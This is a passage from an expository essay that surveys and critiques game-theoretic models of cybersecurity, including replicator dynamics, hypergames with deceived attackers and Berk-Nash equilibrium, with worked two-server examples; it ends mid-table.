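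Hu, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) used equations of this type to choose defences against ransomware, with a parameter for how rational the players are. Hasan, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Cyber Defense Remediation against Advanced Persistent Threat in Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the same approach to a test network modelled on an electricity supplier. The threat was Industroyer, malware that cut off power to a fifth of Kyiv for an hour in 2016. With a precision of 5, their attackers settle on running malicious code 57% of the time, launching denial-of-service attacks 26% and scanning for open ports 17%. The defenders install patches 73% of the time, block suspicious addresses 18% and close unused ports 9%.

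Convergence is easy in this example because the attackers earn 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16 from the three attacks whatever the defender does, so they never have a reason to react. Hasan and colleagues call the defenders' mixture the optimal defence, but a defender who uses it against those attackers earns about 0.18 on average, while one who always patches earns 0.27. The mixture is a forecast of what error-prone defenders will do, so a defender who follows it copies their errors.

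Delays can bring the cycle back. In the logit version of the two-server example, no delay can do so at λ = 1, but at λ = 2 play stops settling once the two sides' combined delay in observing and reacting exceeds about 0.9 units of time. *Same Mean Lag, Different Stability* (Omelchenko, 2026) shows that the way defenders introduce changes matters too. In its model, each side has three strategies, and one side introduces changes either continuously or in scheduled batches, with the same average wait. A small disturbance shrinks by about 1% per unit of time with continuous changes but grows by about 1% with scheduled batches. An organisation that updates its systems only in fixed maintenance windows could therefore keep a cycle going even if a model based on its average delay predicts that play will settle. The result is theoretical, and Omelchenko suggests cyber defence as a possible setting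 but does not test it there.

Chance also matters when populations are small. Tan and colleagues model moving target defence, in which a defender keeps changing features of a system, such as its network addresses, so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. They use the Wright–Fisher process from population genetics. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains that this process replaces a whole generation at once, whereas the related Moran process replaces one individual at a time.

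In the two-server example, suppose there are ten attackers, two of whom hit A, and defenders cover A 80% of the time. Attacking either server earns the same, so each attacker in the next generation copies a random attacker from the present one. The chance that nobody copies an attack on A is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If that happened, attacks on A would disappear until someone tried one again, however profitable they had become.

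### The Teesside model

Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2025) at Teesside University in England built a broader model of whether organisations defend themselves at all. Their paper, *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity*, applies the replicator equation to two large populations, one of organisations and one of attackers. A successful attack costs an organisation w and earns the attacker b_a. Defending costs c_d, attacking costs c_a, and a defence stops an attack with probability v. A defender who avoids a breach gains b_d. The table lists the organisation's payoff first and the attacker's second.

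| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0, 0 | −w, b_a − c_a |
| Defence | b_d − c_d, 0 | vb_d − (1 − v)w − c_d, (1 − v)b_a − c_a |

The model has up to five equilibria. In four of them, all organisations make the same choice and all attackers make the same choice, while the fifth is mixed.

| Equilibrium | Stable when |
|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | c_d > b_d and c_a > b_a |
| No defence, attack | c_d > v(b_d + w) and c_a < b_a |
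| Defence, no attack | c_d < b_d and c_a > (1 − v)b_a |
| Defence and attack | c_d < v(b_d + w) and c_a < (1 − v)b_a |
| Mixed | Never, in the games studied |

In the third row, the text of the 2025 preprint has 1 + v, but its eigenvalues imply 1 − v. The four stable cases are exactly the strict Nash equilibria, as expected from Selten's result.

Bashir and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random and checked which equilibria were stable. Of these games, 98.4% had one stable equilibrium and the rest had two. "Defence and attack" was the most common, at 39.8%, followed by "defence, no attack". When they added an expected fine of 0.1 for attackers, "defence, no attack" became the most common. The journal version, *Co-evolutionary dynamics of attack and defence in cybersecurity* (2026), adds that raising the success rate of defence from 0.2 to 0.8 nearly halves the frequency of successful attacks.

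These percentages describe hypothetical games and depend on the ranges of costs and benefits in the sample, so the 39.8% figure is not an estimate of how often real organisations face constant attack. The sample included only games in which defending and attacking each bring a benefit greater than their cost, which rules out a "no defence, no attack" equilibrium. Its absence from the results is therefore not evidence for Bashir and colleagues' inference that running an unsecured system is unwise.

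The absence of cycles also depends on a questionable payoff. An organisation that neither defends itself nor suffers an attack gets 0, although it avoids a breach just as a defended one does. If it also received b_d, defence would be a waste of money whenever nobody attacked.

With w = 0.8, b_d = b_a = 0.6, c_d = c_a = 0.3 and v = 0.75, the original payoffs lead to a state where every organisation defends itself and nobody attacks. With the changed payoff, organisations would respond to the lack of attacks by dropping their defences, and the attackers would return. The shares then cycle around 67% of organisations defending themselves and 29% of attackers attacking. Defence without attacks, which Bashir and colleagues find best for the two sides combined, is no longer stable.

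### What the incident data can show

Bashir and colleagues compared their results with a dataset of 1,145 publicly known attacks from Tsen, Ko and Slapnicar (2022), *An exploratory study of organizational cyber resilience, its precursors and outcomes*. Small organisations appear in the data more often than large ones, and low or medium users of digital technology appear more often than heavy users. Organisations with strong prevention, detection and recovery appear less often. Bashir and colleagues treat this as validation of their model, which predicts more attacks where defence is weak and attack costs are low.

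The agreement in direction gives the model some support, since the opposite pattern would have counted against it. But every organisation in the dataset had suffered an attack, so the data show how many victims were small, not how likely a small organisation is to become a victim. Suppose a country has 100,000 small firms and 1,000 large ones, and 300 of the small firms and 100 of the large ones report attacks. Three quarters of the victims are small, but a large firm is about 33 times as likely to be a victim. Publicly known attacks may also differ from those that organisations keep secret.

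The comparison also doesn't test the evolutionary part of the theory, because a perfectly rational attacker would prefer weak targets with low attack costs too. To distinguish adaptation from calculation, researchers would need to follow attack and defence rates over time and see whether successful strategies spread, and whether the rates settle down or keep cycling. They would also need to measure the costs and benefits, which Bashir and colleagues drew at random.

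Tsen and colleagues found that stronger prevention, detection and recovery were associated with less severe breaches, but that having cybersecurity roles and following security frameworks were not. A model that represents the quality of defence as a single number, v, can't show which measures improve it.

### One organisation is not a population

Replicator dynamics describe the share of a large population that uses each strategy, but a security manager works for one organisation and rarely knows how well others are doing. Tsen and colleagues write that secrecy about attacks and how organisations manage them makes it impossible for outsiders to judge an organisation's security. An organisation that can't see its competitors' losses may copy defences that are merely popular or well advertised.

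Some models limit whom players can copy. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026), each player can both attack and defend, and interacts only with its four nearest neighbours on a grid. Neighbouring defenders form groups that suppress attacks under a wider range of conditions than when all players interact with each other. *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) adds a few defenders who always use strong protection. Their example makes strong protection more common, but the effect doesn't last unless a subsidy covers these defenders' costs. In both models, players still see the payoffs of those they copy, so the problem of secrecy remains.

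A better reply is that one defender can follow the same equation by learning from experience. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) describes a defender who adjusts a mixed strategy using its own payoffs and signals such as alerts and delays. In the two-server example, the defender can keep a running score of what covering each server would have saved, adding 4 to A's score after each attack on A and 1 to B's score after each attack on B. The defender then sets the odds of covering A at exp(0.1 × (A's score − B's score)).

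If p is 0.8, an attack on A raises it to about 0.86, and an attack on B lowers it to about 0.78. On average, each attack changes the log odds of covering A by 0.1 × (5q − 1). This is the replicator equation with ten attacks as the unit of time. Here p is one defender's probability of covering A rather than a share of a population, and the defender never needs to see anyone else's payoffs.

If a single attacker learns in the same way, the pair will circle the equilibrium just as two populations do. The swings will grow, by more than a quarter per loop at first, because both sides adjust in steps and overshoot. One loop takes about 79 attacks, or more than six years at one attack a month, and the servers' values or the attacker's methods may well change before then. A faster learner would complete the loop sooner but react more strongly to chance. This defender also must know what each server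 is worth and which one the attacker hit. If the defender interprets attacks through a wrong model, learning may lead to a Berk-Nash equilibrium instead.

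## Hypergame equilibrium: players who see different games

In a hypergame, each player has their own view of the game, and some of these views are wrong. A player may misjudge what the others want, overlook some of their options, or not realise that another player exists. By contrast, players in evolutionary models all play the same game, though they may know little about it.

P. G. Bennett introduced the term "hypergame" in 1977. He argued, according to Kovach, Gibson and Lamont's *Hypergame Theory* (2015), that an opponent whose moves look irrational may be choosing sensibly in the game it believes it is playing. Many of the early examples came from military history. In 1940, French commanders expected the main German attack to come through Belgium and planned sensibly for it, which left them unprepared for the one through the Ardennes. Analysts have also modelled the Cuban missile crisis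 as a hypergame. Such reconstructions are easier than predictions, because an analyst who already knows what each side did can usually find a version of the game in which those choices look reasonable.

### Who knows about the mistake

Hypergames have levels, which depend on who knows that the players see different games. In a first-level hypergame, nobody knows, so the attacker and the defender each assume that the other sees the same game they do. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player knows that the games differ. For instance, a defender who has planted false information considers both the real game and the one the attacker sees, while the attacker considers only the latter. At the third level, a player knows that another player knows, as when an intruder suspects a trap. Theorists can define higher levels, but Kovach and colleagues report that these mainly add complication.

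Hypergame levels resemble the levels in level-k models, but players in level-k models usually all reason about the same game. Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems*, note that level-k models could include mistakes about the game itself but rarely do.

### A deceived attacker

Suppose the attacker in the two-server example has found misleading documents and believes that A is worth 1 and B is worth 4, and that the defender agrees. The attacker then expects to earn 1 − p on average from attacking A and 4p from attacking B. The two are equal at p = 0.2, so the attacker expects the defender to cover A only 20% of the time. The same calculation for the defender gives q = 0.8, so the attacker attacks A 80% of the time, expecting it to be low in value but lightly guarded.

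A defender who doesn't know about the mistake still covers A 80% of the time and still loses 0.8 on average, but the outcomes change. The attacker now runs into the defender's cover in 68% of cases instead of 32%, but takes A in 16% instead of 4%.

A defender who does know will always cover A. Only the 20% of attacks that go to B succeed, so the expected loss falls to 0.2. But an attacker who knows the true values and anticipates this plan will always hit B, and the defender will lose 1.0.

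The attacker can also discover the mistake from its own attacks. It expected A to be covered 20% of the time, but A is covered 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the defender. If the attacker's expectation were right, there would be only a 0.8% chance of finding A covered in three attacks in a row.

An attacker who looked only at its average payoff would not notice the deception. If the defender always covers A, the attacker takes B in 20% of cases. Because it believes B is worth 4, it counts this as 0.8 per attack, exactly what it expected, although the true figure is 0.2. The deception ends once the attacker keeps track of where it met resistance or finds out what B is really worth.

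### Competing definitions of the equilibrium

Authors define hyper Nash equilibrium differently, and the definitions can give different answers. In the version Kovach and colleagues describe, each player works out a Nash equilibrium of the game it perceives and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium. When neither side knows about the mistake, this gives p = 0.8 and q = 0.8. Neither player's strategy has to be a good response to what the other actually does.

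Cheng, Chen and Hong (2021), in *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework*, require that. In their definition, the defender's strategy is a best response to the actual attacks, and each attacker's strategy is a best response to the actual coverage, given that attacker's perceived payoffs. With the swapped values, the attacker mixes only if p = 0.2, and the defender, who knows the true values, mixes only if q = 0.2. The expected loss is again 0.8.

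The definition in *Foureye*, by Wan, Cho and colleagues, is closer to the first version. Each player responds optimally to what it believes the other will do, and these beliefs may be wrong.

The first definition suits a single encounter, in which players act on their views of the game before they can test them. Cheng and colleagues' definition better suits play that continues after the players have seen each other's choices. If a paper reports a hyper Nash equilibrium without specifying the definition, the defender could therefore be covering A either 80% or 20% of the time.

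### Strategic and cognitive stability

Cheng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. An outcome is strategically stable if no player wants to change strategy alone. It is cognitively stable if the players also see what they expected, and so have no reason to doubt their views of the game. Bakker and colleagues use a similar test, in which each player does what the other expects, even if their views of the game differ.

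The outcome with p = 0.8 and q = 0.8 meets neither condition. A defender who saw the attacks would switch to covering A all the time, and an attacker who saw the coverage would be surprised. At p = 0.2 and q = 0.2, neither side can gain by changing its strategy, and the attacker sees the coverage it expected.

Even this outcome is cognitively stable only if the attacker is wrong only about its own gains. Cheng and colleagues assume this, so their attacker still knows that the defender would lose 4 at A and 1 at B. If the attacker thought the defender's losses were swapped too, it would wonder why the defender ever covers A when 80% of attacks go to B.

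Stability also removes the benefit of this deception. The defender is willing to mix only if q is 0.2, and at that rate the expected loss is 0.8 for every p. The defender loses no less than if the attacker had known the truth.

Commitment gives the defender another way to benefit. Cheng and colleagues study attackers who watch the coverage before they strike. In the two-server example, a deceived attacker who watches compares 1 − p with 4p. If p is just above 0.2, the attacker prefers B, which the defender covers almost 80% of the time. The table gives the defender's expected loss for three levels of coverage. The attacker in the second column can't watch and hits A 80% of the time.

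| Cover on A | Deceived, can't watch | Deceived, watches | Not deceived, watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 21% | 2.57 | 0.21 | 3.16 |

The best defence against an attacker with this false belief depends on whether the attacker can watch the defender. If the attacker can't watch, the defender should always cover A, but if the attacker can, the defender should mostly guard B, as if it really were the valuable server. Mostly guarding B matches what the attacker believes, so it arouses no suspicion, but it is disastrous if the attacker knows the truth.

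### When is a commitment stable?

Cheng and colleagues state that the best commitment against a single misinformed attacker is always a hyper Nash equilibrium. In the two-server example, this is true of the defender's coverage alone, but not of the coverage and the attacker's choice together. The best commitment is p = 0.2, with the attacker breaking the tie in the defender's favour by hitting B. But if every attack goes to B, the defender's best response is to cover B all the time. The coverage p = 0.2 is part of a hyper Nash equilibrium only if the attacker sometimes hits A as well.

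The error is in a step of the proof that treats any best response to a minimax strategy as part of an equilibrium. The error matters because Cheng and colleagues conclude that the defender can safely use the commitment even if attackers can't observe it. As the table shows, a defender with coverage near 20% can lose far more when a deceived attacker doesn't observe the commitment.

With several attackers, an analyst can check one condition for stability by solving linear equations. Covering a target reduces both an attacker's gain and the defender's loss. For each attacker and target, the analyst divides the first reduction, as the attacker perceives it, by the second. The analyst then looks for a way to redistribute each attacker's effort among the targets it already attacks, so that the attackers' combined effort at each target, weighted by these ratios, is proportional to their actual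 total effort there. If this is possible, the defender's interests are in effect exactly opposed to the attackers' combined interests as the attackers perceive them. It is always possible with one attacker.

Suppose two attackers watch the two servers, and only one believes that the values are swapped. Each attacker gains the value of its target if that server is uncovered, regardless of what the other attacker does. The defender's best commitment is to cover A 80% of the time. The deceived attacker then attacks B, the other is indifferent between the servers, and the defender loses an average of 0.8 to each. Deceiving only one attacker therefore gains the defender nothing. To profit from the deception, the defender would have to cover A only about 20% of the time, and would then lose about 3.2 to the other attacker.

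If the undeceived attacker breaks the tie by hitting A, the condition fails. Its ratio at A is 4/4 = 1, the deceived attacker's ratio at B is 4/1 = 4, and neither attacker has a second target to shift effort to. But the coverage is still part of a hyper Nash equilibrium, in which the undeceived attacker hits A 40% of the time, so the condition can fail even when the coverage is stable.

Cheng and colleagues tested the condition on random games with up to 50 targets or 50 attackers, using 100 games of each size. They report that the commitment was a hyper Nash equilibrium whenever the condition held, and that the condition held in more than 85% of the cases with such an equilibrium. Given the problem in the proof, the first result is plausible for the coverage but not for the full set of choices.

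### Deceptions that last

A defender who can choose what attackers believe has more options. Cheng and colleagues prove that a deception is stable if it leads every attacker to the target that gives the defender the highest payoff when attacked while covered. The defender can then put all its cover there. But attackers must believe that this target is worth attacking even when fully covered.

In the two-server example, an attacker gains nothing from a covered server, so stability and profit are compatible only if the attacker believes that B is worthless. It could then expect the defender to always cover A and still have no better target. If it kept attacking A, the defender would lose nothing. This belief is fragile, however, because an attacker who never succeeds at A loses nothing by trying B.

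Small misperceptions often have no effect. If one target looks much better than the rest, an attacker who slightly misjudges the targets' values will still choose it. Cheng and colleagues turn this into a formula that compares the gap between the best and second-best targets with how quickly the misperception changes their apparent values.

They illustrate it with an invented game in which a government protects five American cities against six forms of terrorist attack. The attackers misjudge their chance of success, which is really 20%. The formula guarantees that their true payoffs won't change if the error is below 4.5 percentage points, and in the simulation the payoffs didn't change until the error exceeded 7.5 points.

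The result also means that deception is useless below a size given by the formula. In another invented game, an administrator could distort how attractive nine kinds of cyberattack appeared to a hacker. The administrator gained nothing until the distortion was twice that size. To work, a deception has to change which target looks best, not just make the best one look slightly worse.

### Attackers with uncertain beliefs

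A defender who plants false information may not know how the attacker interpreted it. To model this uncertainty, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) add probabilities to a hypergame in *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense*. In their model, the attacker receives one of several possible impressions of the system, called types. The defender knows the real system and how likely each type is, but not which type the attacker has.

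Their hyper Bayesian Nash equilibrium requires the defender to respond optimally to the average over the attacker types, and each type to respond optimally given its own impression. If the attacker in the two-server example is equally likely to believe the true or the swapped values, p is 0.8 in equilibrium. An attacker who believes the swapped values always hits B, and one who believes the true values hits A 40% of the time. Overall, 20% of attacks go to A, and the expected loss is 0.8.

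Zhang and colleagues use the earlier stability condition but weight each attacker's ratio by the probability of a type. In random games with five to ten targets and five to ten types, they found that this condition held in at least 75% of the cases where the committed solution was stable. They also repeat the claim that this solution is always an equilibrium when there is only one type, which the swapped-value example contradicts for the same reason as before.

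Their second result is that if the defender's probabilities are wrong by a small enough amount, the defender's equilibrium strategy remains an equilibrium strategy under the mistaken probabilities. In the two-server example the margin is wide, because 80% coverage remains the best commitment for any chance of deception below 80%. Above that point, the best commitment jumps to 20%. A small error near the boundary could therefore lead to a large mistake, and finding out how close the boundary is requires working out the particular game. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated cloud system, which had three possible attacker types, most equilibrium strategies were robust, but those near such boundaries weren't.

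### Attacks on what the defender sees

Attackers can deceive defenders too. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium-enrichment equipment, fed false data to the control system to hide the attack. Bakker and colleagues model attacks of this kind on an automatic controller that chooses the cheapest way to run a system within its operating limits. The attacker alters the controller's information by a limited amount, so that the controller's own choices cause the damage.

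They compare false information about costs with false information about operating limits. Suppose a pump has to run at 40 to 60 units and each unit costs 5, so the cheapest setting is 40. If an attacker makes the unit cost look like 6, the controller will still choose 40. But if the attacker makes the lower limit look like 50, the controller will run the pump at 50, and the true cost will rise from 200 to 250.

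Bakker and colleagues prove a more general version. If the operating limits alone determine the best setting, as in the pump example, small distortions of the costs have no effect. This is not true of their ventilation fan example, where the permitted settings form a smooth circle. There, even a tiny change in apparent costs can move the best setting along the edge. Distorting a limit that affects the controller's choice changes that choice directly.

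A defender who knows about the attack can try to undo it by calculating which distortion the attacker would have chosen and subtracting that from the readings. An attacker who expects this can choose a distortion that does harm after the correction. Bakker and colleagues call this a double bluff. How well the correction works depends on how accurately the defender guesses the attacker's level of reasoning.

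The same researchers later studied repeated hypergames, in which an attacker manipulates a control system over time and the defender can "sweep" it to remove all intruders. According to Wan and colleagues' summary, an advanced attacker can cancel out the benefit of more frequent sweeps, and the defender's worst-case energy costs are disproportionately higher than the average. A defender who judged the system by its average performance would therefore underestimate the danger.

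### Foureye: deception inside a network

Wan and colleagues' *Foureye* models advanced persistent threats, in which skilled intruders work their way through a network over a long period. The simulated network has 500 nodes, mostly connected devices, plus 75 decoys. The attacker moves through up to six stages, from reconnaissance to data theft, and has eight methods of attack. The defender has eight measures. Four are conventional, such as patching software and changing keys, and four use deception: decoy computers, false information about weaknesses, fake keys and hidden network links.

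The game is a first-level hypergame. Players use past moves to estimate what their opponent will do, and allow for being wrong. The method comes from Russell Vane, whose "hypergame expected utility" is a weighted average of the payoff a player expects and the worst payoff the opponent could cause. The weight on the worst case is the player's fear of being outguessed. For the two-server defender who always covers A, the expected loss is 0.2 and the worst is 1.0, so a weight of one half gives a weighted loss of 0.6. Wan and colleagues replace the fear of being outguessed with a measure of the player's uncertainty.

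The simulation ran 100 times for each data point and compared four cases: with and without deception, each under perfect and imperfect information. The network survived longest when the defender used deception and the players had imperfect information. Yet the same case gave the defender the lowest expected utility, because deceptive measures cost more and an uncertain defender doesn't always choose the best measure.

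The result doesn't isolate the effect of misleading the attacker. With deception, the defender lets low-risk intruders stay in the network, and the model assumes that watching them improves the intrusion detector. Without deception, the defender removes intruders as soon as it detects them. The longer survival may therefore come partly from better detection. A fairer comparison would let the defender watch intruders in both cases.

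Wan and colleagues also assume that deception confuses attackers. With the scaling constant in their formula set to 1, an attacker who can't recognise deception has an uncertainty of 63% after one period of observation if the defender uses no deception, and 86% if the defender uses it. After ten periods, the figures are about 10% and 18%. These figures are calculated rather than measured on real intruders, and only experiments can show whether decoys fool people this much.

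The simulation also tracks how often the attacker's and the defender's perceived equilibria match. With deception and imperfect information, they seldom match at first, but they match more often as each side watches the other. Letting intruders stay gives the defender more information, but it also gives the intruders time to correct their view of the game.

### Is a hypergame just a Bayesian game?

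Before Bennett wrote, economists already had a standard way to model players with different information. In three papers published in 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi showed how to turn uncertainty about the game into uncertainty about the players' types. In the resulting Bayesian game, chance picks each player's type, and players know their own type but use probabilities to reason about the others. Critics can argue that a hypergame is just a Bayesian game described in other terms.

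Some of the security models support that view. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the defender's payoffs don't depend on the attacker's type, so the hyper Bayesian Nash equilibrium satisfies the same equations as an ordinary Bayesian one. They use Harsanyi's method to prove that it exists. Cheng and colleagues' equilibrium is the ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game in which attackers really have the payoffs they think they have. In the two-server example, an attacker who wrongly values B at 4 behaves exactly like one who has a private reason to value B at 4.

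Yasuo Sasaki and Kyoichi Kijima showed in 2012 that theorists can rewrite at least some hypergames as Bayesian games. According to Bakker and colleagues, Sasaki and Kijima also gave reasons not to. A hypergame can describe what players think more simply and naturally, especially when a player is unaware of an option or an opponent. Someone who has never thought of an attack route hasn't assigned it any probability, even a low one. Some hypergame ideas, including stability under misperception, also have no counterpart in the Bayesian version.

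Zhang and colleagues add that Bayesian games usually start all players with the same prior, the probabilities they hold before they learn anything. If that common prior gives the truth some chance, a player can't start out certain of a false picture. A Bayesian modeller could represent the deceived attacker only by letting the two sides start from different priors, which gives up an assumption that many applications of Harsanyi's method rely on.

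The difference is greatest when evidence arrives. Suppose the deceived attacker allows a 1% chance that the documents are false and that the defender covers A 80% of the time. Each time the attacker finds A covered, the odds that the documents are false rise fourfold. After four such attacks, the attacker thinks there is a 72% chance of deception. An attacker who starts out certain that the documents are true stays certain however often A is covered. If that attacker then opens B and finds it worth only 1, it has seen something it considered impossible, and the rules of probability don't determine what it should believe next.

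Hypergame theorists have to supply another rule for such moments. Kovach and colleagues describe one by Bahman Gharesifard and Jorge Cortés, in which a player who sees an unexpected move changes its beliefs about the opponent's preferences until the move makes sense. These changes can make its beliefs inconsistent, so a modified version assumes that the opponent has perfect information and always plays its best strategy. An attacker who followed the modified rule and found A always covered might correctly conclude that A was valuable, but a defender could mislead the same attacker by heavily guarding an empty server.

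## Berk-Nash equilibrium: learning with a wrong model

Players in a hypergame need an extra rule for changing their minds when they see something they thought impossible. Players in a Berk-Nash equilibrium learn from everything they see, but only by choosing among the models they already have in mind, all of which may be wrong. In 2017, for example, security researchers at first took the malware NotPetya for a version of Petya, a known ransomware program, so many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. As Hammar and colleagues recount, the attackers wanted destruction rather than money, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

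Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, point out that economists know their own models are often wrong, yet usually assume that the people in those models have correct ones. One of their examples, based on a story by Tversky and Kahneman, is an instructor who praises or criticises students. If results depend only on luck, a student who has just done badly will usually do better next time, and one who has just done well will usually do worse. An instructor who overlooks this will conclude from experience that criticism helps and praise does harm.

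Esponda and Pouzo prefer to assume that the instructor ignores luck, and to derive the belief in criticism from the data. The belief can then change with the circumstances. A theorist could instead assume the belief directly, but Esponda and Pouzo treat such a fixed misperception as a special case, in which the player has only one model and so has nothing to learn.

### Measuring how well a model fits

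Suppose a share q of attacks really hit server A, and a model puts that share at m. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model is

K = q ln(q/m) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m)),

where a term that starts with zero counts as zero. K is zero if the model is right and positive otherwise. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much worse the model predicts an average attack than the true probabilities would.

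The model whose prediction is closest to the true frequency isn't always the best fit. If 72% of attacks hit A, a model that predicts 90% is closer than one that predicts 50%, but its divergence is higher (0.128 versus 0.100). The 90% model fits worse because it gives attacks on B a probability of only 10%, so each one that occurs adds a large penalty.

This measure follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities from evidence. Each observation multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. After t attacks, the odds have shifted towards the better-fitting model by a factor of about e^(td), where d is the difference between the two models' divergences. The probability of the worse model therefore shrinks towards zero, even if the better one is also wrong. The statistician R. H. Berk studied such learning in 1966, and the equilibrium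 is partly named after him.

In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given that player's belief, and the belief puts weight only on the models that diverge least from what the player observes when everyone follows these strategies. A Nash equilibrium also requires each strategy to be optimal given the player's belief, but the belief must be correct.

### A defender with two wrong models

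Suppose the two-server defender considers only two models, in which A receives either 50% or 90% of attacks. The attacker, who has no such limits, always hits B.

| Defender's model | Divergence when all attacks hit B | Expected loss if covering A | Expected loss if covering B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A receives 50% | 0.69 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A receives 90% | 2.30 | 0.1 | 3.6 |

The 50% model fits better, so the defender comes to believe it and always covers A. The attacker's best response is then to hit B, and neither side has a reason to change. The defender loses 1.0 in every round, although covering A 80% of the time would guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.8.

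More data only makes the defender more confident in the 50% model. An attack on B has probability 0.5 under that model and 0.1 under the 90% model, so each attack multiplies the odds in favour of the 50% model by five. If the defender starts with even odds, they reach nearly ten million to one after ten attacks. But even under the 50% model, the chance of ten attacks in a row on B is less than 0.1%. Bayes' rule only compares the two models with each other, so updating can't show that both are wrong.

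A competent security team would surely become suspicious if it lost twice as much as it expected in every round. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that in Berk-Nash equilibrium only the outside analyst considers that a model may be wrong, and examines players who consider that possibility too. Berk-Nash equilibrium is more convincing when the gap between expected and actual losses is hard to notice, for instance because losses are rare or vary a lot.

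Adding one more wrong model can solve the defender's problem. Suppose the defender also considers a model in which A receives 10% of attacks. If every attack hit B, this model would fit best and the defender would cover B, but the attacker would then switch to A. An equilibrium is possible only where the 10% and 50% models fit equally well, which happens when q is about 0.27. If the defender assigns 75% probability to the 10% model and 25% to the 50% model, the average forecast is 20%, and the defender is willing to mix. At p = 0.8, the attacker is willing to mix too.

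The expected loss is back to 0.8, although none of the three models is correct. The defender needed models above and below 20%, the rate at which the best choice switches from one server to the other. A defender who always believed the 50% model would have kept covering A.

### Does learning lead to an equilibrium?

Players' choices affect the data they learn from, so even a single decision-maker with a wrong model may be unable to settle on one choice. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist with no costs can charge 2 and sell 34 units on average, or charge 10 and sell 2. Charging 2 is better, since it earns 68 instead of 20. But the monopolist considers only a limited range of straight-line demand curves, none of which fits both sales figures.

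If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts that it would sell 10 units at a price of 10 and earn 100. If it always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts a higher profit at 2. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 about 35 times out of 36. Occasionally charging 10 lowers the sales it expects at that price just enough to make the two prices look equally profitable.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, under conditions that mainly require players not to rule out events that can happen. They also prove that if players learn by Bayes' rule, payoffs are subject to small random disturbances, and behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium. This result doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle.

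If the players' models include the truth and only one model fits the data best, the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If the models include the truth but several fit the data equally well, it is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players are right about everything they observe but may be wrong about the results of choices they never try. The defender with two models is worse off, because it is wrong even about attacks it observes.

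According to *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026), a player whose initial beliefs are concentrated near a wrong equilibrium belief can stay there even if the correct model is among the possibilities they consider. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) shows that this can happen even to players who plan ahead optimally and so consider what they could learn by experimenting. In its setting, the player has to learn both the intercept and the slope of a line. A player who keeps making nearly the same choice sees only one part of the line, which many combinations of intercept and slope fit almost equally well. The two-server defender avoids this problem because they see every attack, whichever server they cover.

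### Conjectural online learning

Hammar and colleagues brought these ideas to computer security with a method called conjectural online learning. In their game, an attacker tries to take over a network's servers. At each step, the attacker either tries to compromise another server or waits, and the defender either restores all the servers or lets them keep running. The attacker sees everything, but the defender sees only security alerts, which ordinary users can also set off. The defender therefore has to estimate how many servers the attacker controls.

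In Hammar and colleagues' experiments, s compromised servers cost the defender s^1.25 per step, so one server costs 1 and ten cost about 18. Restoring the servers costs 1 if nothing is wrong, because it interrupts service, but earns 1 if it removes an intruder. If there is only one server and the defender thinks it is compromised with probability b, waiting costs b on average in the current step and restoring costs 1 − 2b. A defender who considered only that step would therefore restore the server once b passed one third. Hammar and colleagues prove that, with one server, the defender always has a best response of this threshold form, though the threshold depends on the attacker's strategy and the future costs.

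Neither side needs a correct model of the game. The defender may be wrong about how often attacks succeed, how many alerts users cause, or how many steps ahead the attacker plans. The attacker may also have a wrong model, but knows the defender's conjectures and how far ahead the defender looks.

At each step, the defender uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the possible models, then draws one model at random according to those probabilities. The defender then chooses an action using rollout, which starts with a simple base strategy, such as restoring the servers when the chance of an intrusion reaches 75%. The defender works out the consequences of different actions over the next few steps, assuming the base strategy is followed after that, and chooses the action that looks best. The attacker plans in the same way.

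The proofs guarantee less than they might seem to. Rollout never does worse than the base strategy according to the defender's own model, but that model may be wrong, as when the two-server defender expected to lose 0.5 and lost 1.0. A second result limits how far rollout can fall short of the best response if the model predicts the next ℓ steps correctly. The largest possible shortfall is that of the base strategy multiplied by

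2γ^ℓ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the weight of each step's costs relative to those of the step before. In most of the experiments γ was 0.99 and ℓ was 1, which gives a factor of 198. The factor falls below 1 only if the defender looks more than 500 steps ahead, and computing time grows exponentially with ℓ. Rollout may work much better than this in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from tests.

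Hammar and colleagues prove that beliefs about the game concentrate on the best-fitting models as long as the true parameters stay fixed. If play converges too, it converges to their version of Berk-Nash equilibrium. They don't prove that play will converge, and their version adds a stationarity condition that some games may not meet.

### Tests on the method

To test the method, they built a virtual copy of an IT system with 64 servers and ran ten types of attack on it. They used about 100,000 measurements of the resulting alerts in their simulations. In one simulation, the defender was unsure whether the attacker looked one or two steps ahead, and worked out which after five steps. In another, every attempted attack succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates of up to 80%. As the theory predicts, the defender's beliefs concentrated on the best-fitting of these wrong rates.

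The table compares how long different methods took to converge. A lookahead is a possible number of steps that the attacker plans ahead.

| Method | What it looks for | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
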